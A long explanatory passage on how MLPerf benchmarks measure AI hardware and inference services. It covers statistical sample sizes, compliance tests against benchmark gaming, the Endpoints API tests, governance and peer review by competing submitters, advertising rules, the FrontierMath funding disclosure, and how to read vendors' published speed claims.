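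*n* = 6.6349 × 0.99 × 0.01 ÷ 0.0005² = 262,742

MLPerf rounds this up to a multiple of 8,192 (2 to the power 13), which gives 270,336 queries. The requirement falls quickly for less demanding claims:

| Share of queries within the limit | Margin (percentage points) | Queries needed | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 23,886 | 24,576 |
| 95% | 0.25 | 50,425 | 57,344 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 262,742 | 270,336 |

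The required number of queries rises steeply because the margin shrinks along with the share of queries that may miss. Substituting the margin into the formula gives *n* = 400 × *z*² × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). The ratio *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is 9 for a 90% claim and 99 for a 99% claim, so the stricter claim needs 11 times as many queries.

The margin applies to the share of queries, not to the response time. If exactly 99% of queries in a full-length test meet a 15-millisecond limit, the true share is probably between 98.95% and 99.05%. The result does not show how late the other responses were. A system would pass whether its slowest 1% took 16 milliseconds or ten seconds.

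The formula also assumes that queries are independent, which is not quite true in a queue. One slow batch delays every query behind it, so late answers tend to cluster, and the real uncertainty is larger than the formula's estimate. Taking the lowest result from five server runs partly helps, because a single lucky run cannot set the score.

The number of queries determines how long some tests take. A server that handles 10,000 queries per second would finish 270,336 queries in 27 seconds, but MLPerf requires it to run for at least 60 seconds so that the chip's power management can settle. In the multistream scenario, sending the same number of queries at 50-millisecond intervals takes 3.75 hours.

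The designers required only 1,024 queries for the single-stream scenario so that phones and other small devices could finish quickly. With so few queries, the same formula gives a margin of about 2.4 percentage points on the 90th-percentile claim, almost five times the 0.5 points in the table.

### What closed entries may not do

Even with LoadGen timing the answers, a submitter could raise its score in ways that would not help a customer. The rules for closed entries therefore ban several techniques:

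- **Retraining the model or pruning it.** Pruning means removing some of the weights. Companies do both in practice, but closed entries must all run the same model.
- **Caching answers.** Real services store the answers to common queries. Google Translate, for example, does not work out "I love you" afresh each time. But MLPerf's datasets are small enough for a large system to store every answer, and the score would then measure memory.
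- **Exploiting the random seed.** LoadGen uses a fixed seed, so its traffic follows the same sequence in every run. A submitter could work out in advance when each burst will come and prepare for it, which no real website can do.
- **Exploiting the dataset.** Submitters may not use the statistics of the test data to speed up their systems.

Submitters' software is often secret, so reviewers cannot always find violations by reading code. The organisers wrote compliance tests that change one part of the benchmark and compare the results:

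| Compliance test | What changes | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in performance mode | LoadGen stores a random selection of answers during a speed run | The answers differ from those in the accuracy run |
| Caching | One run uses only different inputs, and another repeats inputs | The run with repeats is much faster |
| Alternative seeds | LoadGen uses a different seed | Speed falls |
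| Custom dataset | The reviewers substitute new data | Speed or accuracy changes markedly |

The first of these prevents a system from giving accurate answers in the run where LoadGen checks accuracy and less accurate ones in the separate run where it measures speed.

Jiang describes later audits that went further. The auditor reruns chosen tests on the submitter's machine and compares the results with the published ones, usually treating a 2% difference as material. To check for stored answers, the auditor can ask the submitter to damage the model slightly, for example by removing a layer. A system that uses the model to produce its answers should then run at about the same speed but give bad answers. If the answers stay good, they are probably not coming from the model. The auditor can also ask for evidence that the software speeds up models outside MLPerf.

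In the first round, reviewers found about 40 issues in some 180 closed results, and MLPerf released 166 of them. Some entries missed the accuracy target, exceeded the response limit or ran too few queries, while others were based on a misreading of the rules. Reddi and colleagues do not report how many of the issues were deliberate. Since MLPerf withheld only about 14 results, most of the issues must have been minor or fixable. Automatic checks found many of the issues, and about three engineers went through the submissions by hand. The round also produced 429 open results.

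### Testing through a live interface

Language models fit this design less well than image recognition models do. ResNet-50 returns one label per photograph, and every photograph takes about the same amount of work. A chatbot may return ten tokens or ten thousand, and users see the answer as it is generated. Its speed therefore has at least three measures: the time to the first token, the interactivity (how many tokens per second each user receives) and the throughput (how many tokens per second the whole system produces).

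Many companies also rent the models they use. They send requests to a provider's application programming interface (API), the web address through which one program uses another, and have no access to the machine that runs the model. According to MLCommons, the load generator and the software serving the model ran as one local process in the older suite. This made it hard for an outsider to test a commercial service.

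MLPerf Endpoints separates the two. Its client sends requests over a network, as a customer's program would, and needs only the address of the service, so the same test can cover a company's own machines, rented machines and a finished service. After the demonstration in March 2026, results for version 0.7 came out in July and for version 1.0 in November. The older suite has continued alongside it, and NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* cites September results from its version 6.1 round.

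When a separate client sends the queries, that client may be the slowest part of the test. *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks* (2026) describes a trial in which several load generators had to send 1,000 queries per second. vLLM Bench and Inference X, which each ran as a single process, reached 146 and 443. Inference Perf, which divides the work among several processes, sent all 1,000, and reached 4,998 when the target was 5,000. Someone using either slower tool could easily have blamed the server for the client's limits. MLCommons built the Endpoints client with separate worker processes to avoid this problem.

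A harder problem is that testers can tell little from a service's address about the system behind it. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The slowest produced 248 tokens per second and the fastest 2,988, and their scores on a mathematics contest also differed by around ten percentage points.

Services may gain some of their speed from shortcuts that make answers less accurate. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 services with copies of the same models that the firm ran itself, and 24 scored significantly lower. Providers use less precise weights, limit the length of answers and sometimes introduce bugs. A service that cuts its answers short also finishes sooner, so it could score better on a test that measures only speed.

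Endpoints therefore still requires accuracy tests. MLCommons publishes a program that checks submissions and rejects any that score below the quality target. Version 1.0 added checks during the speed runs. Many of its tests involve agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor. NVIDIA (2026) explains that the benchmark compares the agents' tool calls with reference values while it measures speed, and separately tests whether the system can fix real software faults. Workato, a business software company that contributed some of the tasks, says the checks work at three levels to stop a system from winning by cutting answers short.

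These checks can catch a service that has become noticeably worse, but an auditor who can reach the model only through a web address cannot do everything they could with the machine itself, such as removing a layer from the model. A provider can also change the software or hardware behind the address after the test, so a customer may later get a different speed from the same service. Entries in the Standardized division, at least, must include their source code.

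The ban on caching is also hard to apply cleanly to agents. An agent sends the growing history of its work with each request. In the version 1.0 tests, the median request grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. NVIDIA's system kept its computations for the earlier part of the history and processed only the new text. This method does not store finished answers, and it would also benefit a customer running agents.

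### A curve of at least seven points

The server scenario gives each system a single score at one response-time limit, which is of little use to a buyer with a different limit. A programmer waiting for code may want 100 tokens per second, while a company summarising documents overnight may not care how long each one takes.

An Endpoints entry is a curve of results from running the test at different levels of concurrency, the number of requests in progress at once. With few requests, each user gets fast answers but much of the machine is idle. As the number rises, total throughput increases until the machine is fully used, while each user's answers slow down. If a system produces 3,200 tokens per second for 64 users, each gets about 50 tokens per second.

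The submission checker requires between 7 and 32 measured points, with at least one in each of four load regions, from very light to heavy. Each point has a minimum duration, and the minimum number of queries depends on the dataset. These rules make it harder to publish results only for the load at which a system looks best.

MLCommons plots the results as steps rather than joining the points with a smooth line. Suppose a system runs well with 16 users but badly with 64 because it runs out of memory at 40. A smooth line would suggest a respectable speed at 48 users, which the system never achieved. David Kanter says in Nutanix's *New Gold Standard Metrics for AI Performance Click into APIs* (2026) that showing only measured points prevents performance from being misstated by 20% to 30%.

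Submitters may change the system's settings for each point on the curve, so a customer who installs the system with fixed settings may match the curve at only one load. The file layout that the checker expects has a single accuracy result for the whole curve, although settings that suit a heavy load might affect the answers differently from those that suit a light one. The checks during speed runs in version 1.0 reduce this risk.

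Queries also arrive differently now. The Endpoints client can generate Poisson traffic, but the checker accepts only entries with fixed concurrency, where the client keeps a set number of requests in progress and sends a new one only when another finishes. *AgentPerfBench* (2026), another test of systems that serve agents, uses the same method. The method suits agents because an agent cannot take its next step until the model has answered.

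But fixed concurrency strains a system less than public web traffic can. Suppose a client keeps 64 requests in progress and each takes 8 seconds, so the system completes 8 per second. If the system slows down and each request takes 16 seconds, the client sends only 4 per second. Real visitors would keep arriving at 8 per second, and the queue would grow by 4 every second. The Endpoints curve shows how fast a system works at a steady load, but the older server scenario is a better test of how it handles bursts.

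Neither design establishes what a system costs. Kanter told Nutanix that the total cost of owning a system has been hard to standardise because it depends on things like the local price of electricity, and that MLCommons was asking the industry for ideas.

### Results at any time of year

MLPerf Inference has two rounds a year, a schedule that suited a time when new hardware was the main source of progress. Software now changes much faster. Nutanix cites an analysis by Steve McDowell of NAND Research, who found that one type of NVIDIA system had become 2.77 times as fast per chip on a reasoning test in six months, almost entirely because of better software. By the end of a six-month cycle, a published result could badly understate the speed a customer would get.

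Endpoints accepts submissions all year, as SPEC and the TPC do. A company can add points to its curve as its software improves, and MLCommons expects vendors to include results when they announce new products. Peer review and audits remain part of the process.

The drawback is that submitters no longer share a deadline. Two curves shown side by side may come from submissions made months apart, and the newer system may lead partly because its software is more recent. A company can also wait for a competitor's result and keep tuning until it has a better one.

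Rolling publication also makes it easier to advertise a result before anyone has reviewed it. On 16 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that its newest system far outperformed its predecessor in Endpoints version 1.0. MLCommons had verified the older system's result but not the newer system's. NVIDIA labelled the new result provisional and said in a footnote that it could still change during peer review.

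## Reviewing submissions and governing the suite

Before MLCommons publishes the results of an MLPerf round, submitters, many of which sell competing products, inspect the code and logs behind one another's entries. They can object to an entry, require a correction or vote to reject it, and they can also vote in disputes about their own entries.

This process comes from the May 2024 version of MLCommons' submission rules, which have changed over the years. For example, companies originally had at least 60 days to bring a preview system to market, and by 2024 they had at least 140. The biggest change since then is MLPerf Endpoints, which accepts results all year and so cannot follow a timetable built around a shared deadline. It also cannot draw voters from the companies that entered the same round, as the 2024 rules do, because it has no rounds. Its entries go through MLCommons' automatic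 checks and then appear as proposed additions to a shared code repository.

### Choosing the tasks

Planning for a new test starts 28 weeks before the submission deadline. Rounds of the same suite are about 26 weeks apart, so planning for a new test begins before companies have submitted to the previous round.

| Weeks before the deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 | The working group decides how many tests it can handle |
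| 26 | Members propose areas to add or drop, and the groups for different suites compare plans |
| 24 | One person takes charge, task forces draft proposals, and the group forms an advisory board |
| 20 | The advisory board approves a proposal, and the choice of model becomes final |
| 16 | The code is complete, apart from bug fixes |
| 12 | Reference convergence points are due (training only) |
| 4 | Bug fixes end |

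The inference group fixes the model 14 weeks before the deadline and the code nine weeks before, both later than the training group does. Each group may add at most two tests per round and normally aims for one or none. Results are published almost four weeks after the deadline, so a training model chosen on schedule was selected nearly six months before its first results appear.

The advisory board is meant to bring in people who do not submit results, and it can reject a proposed test. The working group must then accept the test too, by a vote if its members cannot agree. This stage matters as much as the later review, because a test can favour one company's chips without anyone breaking a rule. AMD, for instance, says it has helped define the workloads and rules of Endpoints since the project began, and it was one of the first five submitters.

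### From the deadline to publication

Companies register at least eight weeks in advance and upload encrypted files so rivals cannot see their results early. On a Friday soon after the deadline, the chair sends all submitters a summary of the results, and they can then inspect one another's code.

Each submitter has to review at least one other. The rules rank submitters by number of results and pair them off from the top, so the largest entrants examine each other. The next three weeks go as follows:

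1. **Objections.** A reviewer files an objection that cites the lines of code and the rule they break. Other companies can add their names to it. If every objector has withdrawn by Friday, the objection lapses. Audit results are due the same day.
2. **Responses.** The submitter replies on Monday and may simply agree to fix the problem. The committee settles the easy cases on Tuesday and the rest on Thursday.
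3. **Corrections.** The submitter changes its code and asks the objector to confirm the fix. If they still disagree, the committee can accept the fix, move the entry to the open division or ask the submitter to withdraw it. Final code is due on Wednesday.

That Wednesday is also the last day submitters can withdraw results voluntarily. By then they have all known their rivals' scores for more than two weeks, so a company that did badly can pull out before the results are published. A result may therefore be missing because it was poor.

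MLCommons publishes everything on the Wednesday of the fourth week, 26 days after the deadline. Submitters may brief journalists under embargo from that Monday, but must include MLCommons' neutral press release.

Any MLCommons member can still object after publication to a serious error, meaning one whose fix would reduce performance by more than 5%. A panel of at least four MLPerf chairs screens the complaint and, if it has merit, appoints an investigator with no conflict of interest.

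### Who votes

The review committee consists of the working group's chairs, MLCommons' executive director, the president of its board and a representative of each submitter. It tries to reach what the rules call "grudging consensus". If that fails, the submitters vote. Each company gets one vote, and a parent and its subsidiaries count as one company. Rounds can be large, and insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) reported 24 submitters for a single test.

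A simple majority decides between two options. With three or more, the committee compares them in pairs, and an option that beats each of the others wins. If none does, the option with the narrowest worst defeat wins.

People who have not submitted results vote only to break a tie. The review chair casts that vote if neutral and willing. Otherwise it passes to the working group's chairs acting together, and then to the chairs of the power measurement group if the others invite them. If none of these is neutral and willing, a random number generator decides. Two-thirds of the submitters can set the rules aside or exclude an entry they consider deceptive.

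The committee may waive an error that changes performance by less than 2% in total and does not affect the ranking, as long as the submitter corrects it in future rounds. If a mistake makes a system look 1.5% faster than it is, the result can stand if the nearest rival is 10% behind, but not if the rival is 1% behind. The waiver does little harm, since chance alone can move a training result by 2.5% or more.

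Members vote in front of one another, but the agenda, discussions, votes and decisions are confidential. MLCommons may describe a decision in general terms, for example to explain why a rule has to change. It deletes the private repository once the next round is public. Decisions do not set precedents, so a principle binds future committees only if the working group writes it into the rules.

### Competitors as judges

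The rules state that the committee operates by "balance of interests rather than by avoiding conflict of interest", and describe this as a practical response to having competitors among its members.

One argument for the arrangement is expertise, since few outsiders could tell whether a model rewritten for an unfamiliar chip is still equivalent to the reference code. Rivals also have a stronger motive than neutral reviewers to look for subtle violations, because finding one may gain them a place in the table. Reviewers found roughly 40 issues in MLPerf's first inference round, which suggests that they read the submissions carefully. Outsiders cannot see the debate, but they can check the outcome because the code becomes public afterwards. Intel's *What is MLPerf?* singles out this release of the code for praise.

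But members' suspicion of each other protects the public only where their interests differ. A company and its subsidiaries share one vote, but its business partners vote separately, so a dominant chip maker may have allies among the companies that build servers around its chips. Established firms may also share an interest in keeping out a newcomer's unusual design. I would not assume that either has happened, but outsiders cannot check because the votes are secret.

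A dispute from 2022 shows how the committee works. Some companies had submitted late to an inference round, and the committee had voted on what to do. In the MLCommons discussion *Late submissions restricted to only extraordinary circumstances*, working group member Arjun Suresh proposed clearer rules so that nobody could treat that vote as a precedent. Dilip Sequeira of NVIDIA replied that the group had already settled the matter after an earlier late entry, and that the companies now at fault had been members at the time. Suresh answered that many submitters attended only the review meetings and had not known the rule. He also asked whether it was fair to hold a vote for one late company and refuse one to the next. By 2024 the rules allowed a strict 60-minute grace period, and up to 72 hours for events such as hurricanes.

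Voting also costs money. MLCommons' *Get Involved*, in a copy from October 2025, lists dues of $90,000 a year for companies with 500 or more employees, plus $90,000 to join. Companies with 10 to 499 employees pay $18,000 a year plus $18,000 to join. Academics and individuals can join free, as can organisations with fewer than ten employees if the board approves. Governments and non-profits pay the same rates as companies of their size but have no voting rights. A submitter also needs engineers to rewrite and tune the code, review a rival's entry and attend several weeks of meetings. Paying them for this work may cost a start-up more than the dues.

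The people who decide are therefore mostly sellers. MLCommons' board has included employees of Google, NVIDIA, Intel, Qualcomm and Alibaba, alongside a Harvard professor. Buyers can join an advisory council for Endpoints, but they have no vote on disputed entries. Rival reviewers seem well suited to deciding whether an entry obeys the rules, but they are less well placed to decide which tests would be most useful to customers.

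### SPEC's version of peer review

SPEC, the older consortium that tests computers, also relies on its members but does more to separate reviewers from the products under review. SPEC (2024) sets out the policies of its Open Systems Group:

| | MLPerf | SPEC Open Systems Group |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewer | Another submitter with a similar number of results | Someone who should not be a vendor of technology that affected the result |
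| Vote to reject an entry | Simple majority | More than two-thirds, unless the committee has chosen a simple majority |
| How a company earns a vote | By submitting to the round | By attending meetings and doing development work, with a recommended minimum of 48 hours a month |
| If the submitter disagrees | The review committee decides at its final meeting | The submitter can appeal to the steering committee, then the board |
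| Who may submit | Members and approved test partners | Any licensee, though SPEC charges non-members for each result |

SPEC prefers unconnected reviewers but doesn't require them. If none is practical, the chair assigns extra reviewers. Submitters are protected at first because more than two-thirds of voters, or seven out of ten, must agree that an entry breaks the rules. On appeal, the burden shifts to the submitter, because more than two-thirds of the steering committee's vote is needed to accept the entry.

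SPEC is also more open about violations. When it finds one in a published result, it replaces the score with "NC", for non-compliant, and leaves the page up with the reason. For some tests, companies may publish a score without review, but any SPEC member can demand the full details within ten working days, and these become public. SPEC gives the example of a company that claims a score of 1,000 and turns out to have used 50 chips. A rival that scored 999 with 25 chips could then advertise the difference.

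### Rules for advertising

MLCommons can control how companies advertise their MLPerf scores because it owns the MLPerf trademark. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* (November 2025 version) allow companies to use the name only for factual statements about their scores. A company that runs a test without submitting it for review must put "unverified" next to each score and add a footnote saying that MLCommons has not verified the result. It must also wait until two weeks after MLCommons publishes the official results for that version of the test before publicizing its scores.

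Anyone who advertises a score must name the submitter, the test, its version and the system in the main text, and give the entry number in a footnote. NVIDIA lists six entry numbers and the date it retrieved them under its training results from June 2026, so readers can look up the originals.

Companies may compare MLPerf scores only with other MLPerf scores from compatible versions. They have to point out differences in division, availability, number of chips and whether MLCommons verified the result. Claims about energy efficiency have to use measured power. The guidelines give the example of two companies using one type of chip in different configurations:

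| | Images per second | Rated chip power | Measured system power | Images per second per measured watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 1,000 | 250 watts | 500 watts | 2.00 |
| Second company | 900 | 150 watts | 400 watts | 2.25 |

The second system is 12.5% more efficient. If its maker divided by the chips' rated power instead, it could claim a 50% advantage, because that rating excludes the power used by the rest of the machine.

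Anyone can report a violation, and the offender then has three business days to take the material down. MLCommons can also require a correction, criticise the company publicly or ban it from submitting. For repeated violations, it can permanently mark the company's results as non-compliant. If the company and MLCommons' officials cannot agree, the dispute may go to a vote of the working group, so competitors may again decide the outcome.

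### A single tester

Some organisations run every test themselves, which avoids the problem of rival submitters and lets them fix mistakes quickly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis corrected the answers to two questions in a test of how well services handle long documents, and increased the number of repeats from 10 to 25. The average margin of error fell from 4.7 points to 2.6. The firm could make these changes without a vote from the companies it tests, but those companies also have no formal way to overrule a bad decision.

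InferenceX, a speed benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis, makes up for this partly by being open. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX API reference*, anyone can download the data without an account, and a typical record includes the software version, the configuration and a link to the run. A chip maker that thinks a result is unfair can check whether the tester used outdated software.

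Readers cannot tell from published data who paid for the testing or lent the machines. Signal65, a commercial testing firm, labels each result in its PINNACLE series as self-initiated or commissioned by a customer. It also gives vendors a fixed period to point out factual errors and does not delay publication at their request.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, kept two sets of 120 puzzles each hidden for its ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, released in 2025. One set is for commercial models, which run on their developers' servers, so the developers could in principle record the questions. The other is for a contest in which entrants hand over their programs to run without internet access. Hidden questions are harder to train on, but outsiders cannot check them for mistakes.

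### Who owned FrontierMath

How far a private test set can be trusted also depends on the contract under which it was made. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems written with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, far more than any earlier model. Around the same time, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support, which earlier versions had not mentioned.

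Many people learned of the connection only in January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch complained about it on the forum LessWrong. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, had access to most of the questions and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. It had told some, but not all, of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it had not named the company. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to disclose.

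No evidence emerged that OpenAI had trained on the problems, and Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed the score was legitimate. But a developer can benefit from a test set without training on it, by trying many versions of a model, or many prompts and settings, and keeping whichever scores best. OpenAI had also run the December test itself. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, although both the model and the test set-up had changed.

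Epoch added safeguards. It withheld the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI, ran its own evaluations and disclosed who had access to what. For Tier 4, a harder set introduced in 2025, it kept 20 problems to itself. If a model did much better on the problems OpenAI had seen than on the others, that would be a warning sign. The check is rough because each of the 20 problems is worth five percentage points. OpenAI also still had access to problems that its competitors did not.

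### Checking a benchmark's independence

Someone deciding how far to trust a benchmark can ask:

- Who paid for it, and did the organisers disclose this before the first results came out?
- Who owns the questions, and which developers have seen the questions or answers? Is the ban on training in writing?
- Who ran the test that produced this particular score?
- Do the companies being tested help choose the tasks? Can customers or other outsiders block a bad choice?
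- Who votes on a disputed result, and may they vote on their own?
- What do membership, hardware and engineering cost, and which competitors are missing as a result?
- Can a company withdraw a poor result after seeing its rivals' scores?
- Can outsiders get the code, settings and logs, or repeat the test?
- When the organisers find an error after publication, do they leave a public record of it?

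## Reading a published speed result

In autumn 2026, NVIDIA compared its new Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet that links 72 AI processors, with the older GB300 NVL72. The new machine was up to twice as fast per chip in MLPerf Training and had up to 3.7 times the throughput in MLPerf Inference. In MLPerf Endpoints, it produced more than ten times as much text per kilowatt. The tests use different units, so a buyer who saw only one result could badly misjudge the machine.

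### Nine checks

The checks below are in the order a reader should make them. The first five show whether two results are comparable, so a mismatch on any of them may rule out a comparison. Training results have no scenario or operating point, so those two checks apply only to inference.

| Check | What to find | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Version | The suite, its version and the individual test | Comparing times for different tasks |
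| 2. Division | Whether the entry had to match the reference model | Crediting the hardware with a gain that came from changing the model |
| 3. Category | Whether customers can get the system | Planning around a machine that is not on sale |
| 4. Number of chips | How many chips ran the test | Mistaking a bigger system for a better chip |
| 5. Scenario | How the queries arrived | Expecting offline speeds on a busy website |
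| 6. Operating point | How many requests were in progress, and how fast each user got an answer | Taking a system's total output for the speed a user would see |
| 7. Accuracy | The quality target, and whether the system met it | Paying for speed that comes from worse answers |
| 8. Power | The measured power of the whole system | Judging efficiency by a chip's rated power |
| 9. Verification | Whether MLCommons has reviewed the result | Treating a company's own claim as a reviewed one |

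The version is easy to get wrong because each MLPerf suite numbers its own releases. Inference v6.1 came out in September 2026 and Training v6.1 in November, and the entry numbers in both begin with 6.1. A suite's tests also change between releases. NVIDIA had the fastest time on every training test in both June and November, but two of the seven tests differed between those rounds. MLCommons publishes a table showing which versions are compatible.

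A speed test may use fewer chips than the system's name suggests. In July 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave reported 441,740 tokens per second on a GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 chips, but used only 68 of them. That is 6,496 tokens per second per chip. Dividing by 72 would give 6,135. MLCommons had verified the total, but CoreWeave calculated the per-chip figure itself and labelled it unverified.

MLCommons publishes short statements from submitters alongside the results, and readers can also mistake these for MLCommons' own judgement. *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (MLCommons, 2026) includes a notice that the statements do not reflect MLCommons' views.

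### Who won Training v6.1

*NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026), a post on NVIDIA's blog, announced that the company had won every test in the November training round. *A new Nvidia chip rack beat six of seven industry benchmarks* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the new rack had won six. Both are right, because Koparkar's claim covers every machine with NVIDIA chips, while Rojas's covers only Vera Rubin.

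In the seventh test, DeepSeek-V3, a cluster of 10,240 older GB300 chips had the fastest time. With 1,024 chips each, Vera Rubin took 4.14 minutes and GB300 took 8.03 minutes, so the older chips had the fastest time only because there were more of them.

Those two times are also the source of the advertised twofold gain, since 8.03 ÷ 4.14 is 1.94. The other gains in NVIDIA's comparison were smaller:

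| Test | Chips in each system | Vera Rubin's speed relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 1,024 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | 72 | 1.5 |
| FLUX.1 | 72 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B GRPO | 64 | 1.4 |
| DLRMv4 | 128 | 1.4 |

The median gain is 1.5. Chance can move a language model result by about 5%, so the ratio of two results can easily be off by 7%. The difference between 1.5 and 1.6 may therefore be noise, but the difference between 1.4 and 1.94 is too large to be noise.

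Six of the seven comparisons used at most 128 chips, so they provide little evidence about very large systems. The evidence is better for DeepSeek-V3, where increasing the number of Vera Rubin chips from 256 to 1,024 cut the time from 16 minutes to about four. NVIDIA puts the efficiency of that increase at 97%.

The sweep also depended on who took part, since any NVIDIA time would have come first on a test that no rival entered. Only NVIDIA's platform had results on all seven tests, and about 80% of closed entries ran on its chips.

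### One machine at two loads

Endpoints results need more care, because the same machine can look very different at different loads. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reported two Vera Rubin NVL72 results from Endpoints v1.0:

| Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second per request | Time within which 90% of requests got their first token |
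|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804.3 | 160.9 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,536 | 48,928.6 | 31.9 | 9.2 seconds |

The busy system produced 61 times as much text, but each user received text at a fifth of the speed. At these rates, a 1,000-token answer would take about 6 seconds with five requests and 31 seconds with 1,536. Nexithon says the two results came from the same class of platform, so a buyer should look up the model and the number of chips behind each before comparing them closely.

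Suppose a company wants the first token within half a second and at least 20 tokens per second after that. The busy system generates text fast enough but takes far too long to start, so its high total throughput doesn't help this company. The company should look for the highest load on the curve that meets both limits. Goodput is the number of requests per second that meet every limit, and it can fall while total throughput is still rising.

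The operating point also matters for NVIDIA's claim of a tenfold gain per kilowatt. That comparison used Kimi K3, a large open model, and required an average of at least 50 tokens per second for each user:

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips used | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Total tokens per second | 41,414.2 | 2,210.4 |
| Average tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
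| Time to first token (90% of requests) | 4.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Power | 100.89 kW | 60 kW |
| Total tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |
| Status | Provisional | Verified |

The ratio of 410 to 37 is about 11. But the GB300 was delivering 56.2 tokens per second to each user, above the minimum of 50, while Vera Rubin was almost at the minimum. Endpoints counts only loads that the submitter measured. If the GB300 could have handled, say, 60 requests before dropping to 50 tokens per second, the real gain would be smaller. Vera Rubin's users also waited twice as long for the first token.

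The power figures need checking too. NVIDIA calls them provisioned power in the text but operating power in the footnote. Provisioned power usually means the supply set aside for a machine, which can differ considerably from operating power.

Dividing total output by the number of requests gives only a rough speed per user. In the same table, this method gives 40 tokens per second for Vera Rubin, while the reported speed is 50.4. Nexithon's 31.9 matches the result of the same division, so it may be similarly rough.

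### When speed comes from worse answers

Closed MLPerf entries must meet accuracy requirements, but many published speeds for commercial services come from tests that have none. Artificial Analysis publishes an Endpoint Accuracy Index that measures how much accuracy these services lose. It compares each service with the firm's own reference copy of the model on three tests, which cover tool use, difficult science questions and finding information in long documents.

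A service's index is the average of its three results, each as a percentage of the reference copy's result. The firm counts a service as below the reference only if the index's whole 95% confidence interval is under 100. In November 2026, the firm found 24 of 103 services below the reference. If all 103 had been as accurate as the reference, only two or three would have been counted as below it by chance.

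The problem was much worse for some models than others. All 22 services offering DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched the reference, but 10 of the 26 offering GLM-5.3, another open model, fell short of it. The lowest scored 67.2.

Limits on answer length caused some of the largest drops in score. One GLM-5.3 service capped output at 16,384 tokens, which cut off long reasoning before the model could answer. It scored 7.6% on the science questions, compared with 63.6% for the reference, even though its tokens per second could still look excellent.

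Two services offering GLM-5.3 Flash, a related model, produced about 30% fewer reasoning tokens than the reference and scored about 48.5% on the same questions, compared with the reference's 55.4%. If they generated text at the same rate as the reference, they would finish reasoning about 30% sooner and do better on a test that measured only response time.

All three GLM-5.3 Flash services that used less precise 4-bit weights matched the reference, so a buyer cannot identify the bad services just by asking which number format they use. The index will miss small losses because its average margin of error is about 4.3 points.

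### What the tables leave out

Published results leave out systems that companies choose not to enter. According to taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, Google left its newest chip, Ironwood, out of the April 2026 inference round and had entered none of its own chips in the round before. A company may skip a round because its chip is slow, its engineers are busy, or it has little to gain, so Ironwood's absence alone doesn't show that it is slow. Google did enter Ironwood in the November training round.

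Companies that take part can still skip tests. In the same April round, AMD had no result for DeepSeek-R1, the most advanced model in the suite, and said it planned to submit one in future. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* found the results of NVIDIA, AMD and Intel only partly comparable, because the companies had used different configurations, models and scenarios. A reader counting a company's wins needs to know which tests it entered and which rivals it faced on each.

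The tables also omit prices, and the fastest chip is often not the best value. Nexithon quotes Amazon's guidance on the speed and cost of four NVIDIA chips relative to the small L4. The H200 is the fastest, with about 3.8 times the L4's throughput at 3.5 times the cost. The L40S has 2.5 times the L4's throughput at 1.7 times the cost, so it does about 35% more work per dollar than the H200.

Similarly, if Vera Rubin trains a buyer's model 1.5 times as fast as GB300 but costs more than 1.5 times as much per hour, each training run will cost more. The buyer may still prefer Vera Rubin if finishing sooner is worth the extra money.

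A published time also reflects a lot of engineering that the customer may not be able to repeat. Rojas notes that NVIDIA's own engineers and its cloud partners tuned the November entries. After submitting, NVIDIA got faster times on three of the tests by running newer software on the same chips, though MLCommons has not verified those times. Some submitters try to stay close to ordinary conditions. CoreWeave says it ran its July test on a standard production cluster, with the same network and scheduling software that its customers use.

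The largest omission from a published speed result is the buyer's own workload. Nexithon describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius, who replayed real coding sessions on a machine with eight NVIDIA chips. Adding shared storage for the computations from earlier in each session raised output per chip 3.7-fold. The share of successful requests that got a first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. WEKA has an obvious interest in that result, but the test suggests that a buyer running long coding sessions could gain more from a better storage setup than from the next generation of chips.

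### The case for MLPerf

Much of this criticism applies to headlines, and MLPerf gives readers what they need to check them. Readers can easily scrutinize NVIDIA's sweep because the company had to disclose the number of chips and the entry numbers. MLCommons links each row of its training table to the submitter's code and system description, and it keeps a public log of results that it changed or withdrew after publication. In Endpoints, every point on a curve links to a detailed report of the run. Companies rarely publish any of this for their private tests.

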